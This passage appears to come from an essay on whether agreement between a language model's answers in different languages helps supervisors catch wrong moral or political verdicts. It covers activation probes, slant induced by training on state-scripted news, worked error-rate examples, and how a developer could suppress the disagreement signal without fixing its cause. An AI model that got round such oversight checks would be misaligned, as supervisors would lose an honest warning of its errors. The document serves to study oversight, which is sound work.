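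The main experiment in *Shared Doubt* tested a probe of a model's activations instead of comparing answers. Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model's answer in French was correct, then used it in the other languages without retraining it. Given one right and one wrong answer from Qwen3 8B, the probe rated the right one higher 82% of the time in French and Spanish, 80% in Russian, 70% in English and 64% in Japanese. Guessing would give 50%. Supervisors with an answer key in one language could therefore learn something about which answers to trust in another. But they need that answer key, which they lack for contested moral questions. The probe's success across languages also suggests that the model processes them in similar ways, which is a reason to expect some shared errors.

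There is better evidence that languages give a model access to different knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts about things that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the study's languages. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language raised it by 15 points with the same amount of compute. On more widely documented facts, the gains were 7 and 16 points. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, supports this too. When even the best models answered a question correctly in at least one of two languages, they answered it correctly in both less than half the time.

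When a model draws on different knowledge in two languages but gives the same name or date in both, the match is good evidence that the answer is correct. The difference in knowledge also produces disagreements, which can be useful on political questions, where a supervisor may have no known correct answers to check against.

### Disagreement as a warning

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which prompt had produced each answer. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their choices split about evenly.

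The researchers found a likely cause of the slant in the training data. In the Chinese part of a large open collection of training text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. To test whether such text could produce the slant, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country.

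A supervisor who compares answers across languages can see that something is wrong without knowing much about Chinese politics, while someone who asks only in Chinese cannot see this slant. The method may help with other countries too. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, and found that where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This correlation doesn't prove that state media caused the difference. The same researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held when they repeated the analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

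Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models writing tasks instead of direct questions. They asked for letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues, half related to China and half to the United States. The table shows the percentage of replies that were entirely favourable to the issue in the prompt, such as a Chinese or American policy.

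| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

On the China issues, the percentage rose by 10 to 23 points when the prompt was in Chinese. It also rose by 5 to 8 points on the US issues, so part of the shift may come from a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. But the US list is an imperfect control because it includes topics such as cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, where a favourable reply supports China.

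Overall, changing the language altered stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did. A supervisor who compared several models only in English would therefore miss a large source of variation. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing aligned with the Chinese state in 16% of replies to Chinese prompts and 6% of replies to English ones, and the increase was similar across model families.

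Disagreement between languages doesn't show which answer is at fault. Lim and Röttger found that English prompts favoured the United States and Chinese prompts favoured China, so neither language is a neutral reference. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which a Qwen model followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely in English than in Chinese. Waight and colleagues had grounds to suspect the Chinese answers because they had also examined training text and run a training experiment. But training text may be only part of the explanation, since *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that post-training shapes models' geopolitical preferences.

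A supervisor can still use a disagreement without knowing which side is right. If a model judges in Spanish that it is permissible to refuse to support a neglectful parent, but judges in Arabic that it is not, the supervisor can hold off acting on either verdict and compare the reasons. Perhaps the Arabic answer assumed that the parent had no pension, which someone can check even if nobody can check the moral verdict directly.

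Developers could also remove the warning without fixing the problem. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could translate prompts behind the scenes or train its model until the answers match, which would remove only "a visible symptom" of the influence. Training for agreement already works in mathematics. The method in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* greatly increased the agreement between a small model's answers in different languages.

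### A thousand verdicts

An invented example shows how much the check helps a supervisor. A model gives 1,000 verdicts in English on questions that each have one right answer. Of these, 750 are right, 100 are language-specific errors and 150 are shared errors. A verdict passes the check if the model's answers in four other languages match it.

The check passes 95% of the right verdicts and flags the rest because the model makes a mistake in another language. It passes all of the shared errors, and it also passes 20% of the language-specific errors because the model sometimes happens to make the same mistake in the other languages.

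| | Verdicts | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 750 | 712.5 | 37.5 |
| Language-specific errors | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Shared errors | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 882.5 | 117.5 |

Before the check, 25% of the verdicts are wrong. Of the 882.5 that pass, 170 (about 19%) are wrong, and 150 of those 170 errors (88%) are shared.

Flags are more informative than passes. A pass lowers the chance that a verdict is wrong from 25% to 19%, while a flag raises it to 68%. A supervisor with time to investigate about 118 verdicts will find 80 errors by choosing the flagged ones, but only about 29 by choosing at random. The check is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to investigate first, but too many errors remain among the passes to justify investigating only the flagged verdicts.

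A better translation or more languages could lower the error rate to 17% at best, because even a check that caught every language-specific error and never flagged a right verdict would leave 150 wrong verdicts among the remaining 900. The mix of errors matters much more. If 225 errors were language-specific and only 25 were shared, the original, imperfect check would cut the error rate from 25% to 9%.

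Nobody knows how often models that agree on a moral verdict are both wrong, but shared errors are common when two models check factual claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it "false agreement" when two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models on claims with known answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

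### Why a pass means less as models improve

A more accurate model will give the same answer in different languages more often, even if its errors in each language are independent. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 60% of the time in each of two languages will give matching answers on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. At 90% accuracy, its answers will match on 82%. This increase is harmless by itself, because if the errors are independent, a matching answer is right 69% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

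The check gets weaker when progress removes language-specific errors faster than shared ones, which could easily happen. A model that gets better at Hindi will stop misreading Hindi questions, but it may keep a mistaken view of family duty that it learned from English text. The table compares the model from the example with an invented stronger one. Because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes in other languages, the check passes 99% of its right verdicts. The other pass rates are unchanged.

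| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 750 | 920 |
| Language-specific errors | 100 | 10 |
| Shared errors | 150 | 70 |
| Error rate before the check | 25% | 8% |
| Error rate among verdicts that pass | 19% | 7.3% |
| Share of all errors that the check flags | 32% | 10% |

The stronger model is better in every respect, but its supervisor learns less when a verdict passes the agreement check. Passing multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by 1.4 for the weaker model and by 1.1 for the stronger one. The check flags only about 17 in 1,000 of the stronger model's verdicts, but nearly half of those are wrong.

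Two studies support parts of this account. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that consistency on factual questions rose from 0.35 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma to 0.64 in the 12-billion-parameter version. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) found that, with one prompting method, accuracy and consistency both rose with model size in three model families. These studies measure how often answers match, but not what share of the remaining errors is common to all languages.

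Evidence on that share comes mostly from comparisons between models. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found stronger dependence among highly accurate AI judges, including judges from different companies. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper on liability for professional services that use AI, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than common ones. It seems reasonable to expect the same across one model's languages. In Du and colleagues' study of company pairs, the three best models had some of the most strongly correlated results in Chinese and English.

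But stronger models don't always agree more across languages. *MuBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate than two Gemma models on some tests but less consistent across languages. On tasks for AI agents, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that English's lead over the average of ten other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest Qwen-3.5 model to 12.7 in the largest. The political slant that Waight and colleagues measured was also greater in the stronger models. An AI judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

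A larger model may memorise more of what is distinctive in each language's text, and where it does, comparing its answers across languages will remain useful. Comparison will be less useful where post-training has given a model one settled view. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1's unusual moral judgments were much the same in every language, which suggests that post-training has already given some current models a settled view on some moral questions.

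### Tests to use alongside agreement

A tester should first ask the question several times in one language. If five English answers agree as often as answers in five languages, the translations have added little. Researchers have tried this baseline on science and maths questions. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Qwen2.5-72B gave at least one right answer to 70.0% of science questions when it answered in four randomly chosen languages, and to 65.9% when it answered four times in English. The languages added some variety, although majority voting did not benefit from it. This baseline cannot detect an error shared across the languages.

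Another model might not share that error. Ideally, developers would train one model mostly on Arabic text and another mostly on Hindi text, and use different raters for each. For supervising moral judgments, this is largely a proposal. It would be expensive, the smaller text collections might produce weaker models, and both collections would still contain translations from English. Testers have mostly used existing models from different developers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that such a panel can judge answers well, and that weakly correlated errors are the decisive factor.

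Gorbett and colleagues show why a different model may help less than expected. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on average. If both models accept 20% of false claims, that drop reduces false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the new partner is slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. In their measurements, false agreement with that method was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, it was slightly higher across families than within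 them.

Comparing separate models can still reveal a developer's interventions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed from a group of mostly Western models on topics sensitive in China, while a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. The paper notes that a different comparison group could have changed the result.

Human verdicts from each language can reveal errors that all the models share. Li and colleagues compared 13 models with the human verdicts that came with their dilemmas. People condemned the narrator in 53.6% of the English forum's dilemmas and 50% of the Chinese ones, while the models averaged 39.6% and 29.7%. Twelve models were more lenient than people on the English dilemmas, and all 13 were on the Chinese ones. A test that only compared languages could miss leniency that affects both. But the people who supplied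 these verdicts don't represent all English or Chinese speakers, and they may have been too harsh. Comparing models with people measures how closely their judgments match, so on questions where a model really does know better, its correct answers would be counted as errors.

To check correctness, testers need questions with settled answers. They could ask what a particular statute says about supporting parents, in all five languages, and count how often the model's wrong answers match. They could then estimate the number of shared errors, which was assumed in the thousand-verdict example. Researchers already do similar things with facts. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in another language, so a model gets no credit for being wrong in both. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples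 to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. Using legal questions to estimate shared errors on *moral* questions is a proposal, and its weakness is that a model may misread statutes and misjudge family duty for different reasons.

A tester can prove some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' text answers, these contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of false agreements, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. A tester could adapt the method by asking in Arabic and in English whether the refusal is permissible and whether it is forbidden. But the method cannot detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and a model trained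 to avoid contradictions will make most of its errors this way.

Changing a morally relevant fact, much as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims, would catch a model that always condemns. Applying this test to family duty in several languages is still a proposal. A tester could make the adult too poor to pay and see whether the verdict changes in every language. But people must decide which facts matter, and traditions may disagree about whether neglect cancels a duty of support. A model with a narrow view could also respond sensibly to every change that matters in its own tradition.

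The most direct test of the agreement check would be to give a model a known narrow view and see whether the check detects it. Waight and colleagues did part of this in a training experiment that added a political slant through Chinese text. The slant was strongest in Chinese, with some spillover into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. Comparing the model's Chinese and English answers would have a good chance of detecting the slant.

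A view that enters through English is the harder case. The proposed experiment with an invented legal code and mistaken English commentary would show whether the check can detect such a view. The result might not apply exactly to views a model absorbs during its original training, because, as Good Authority notes, recently added documents tend to influence a model more.
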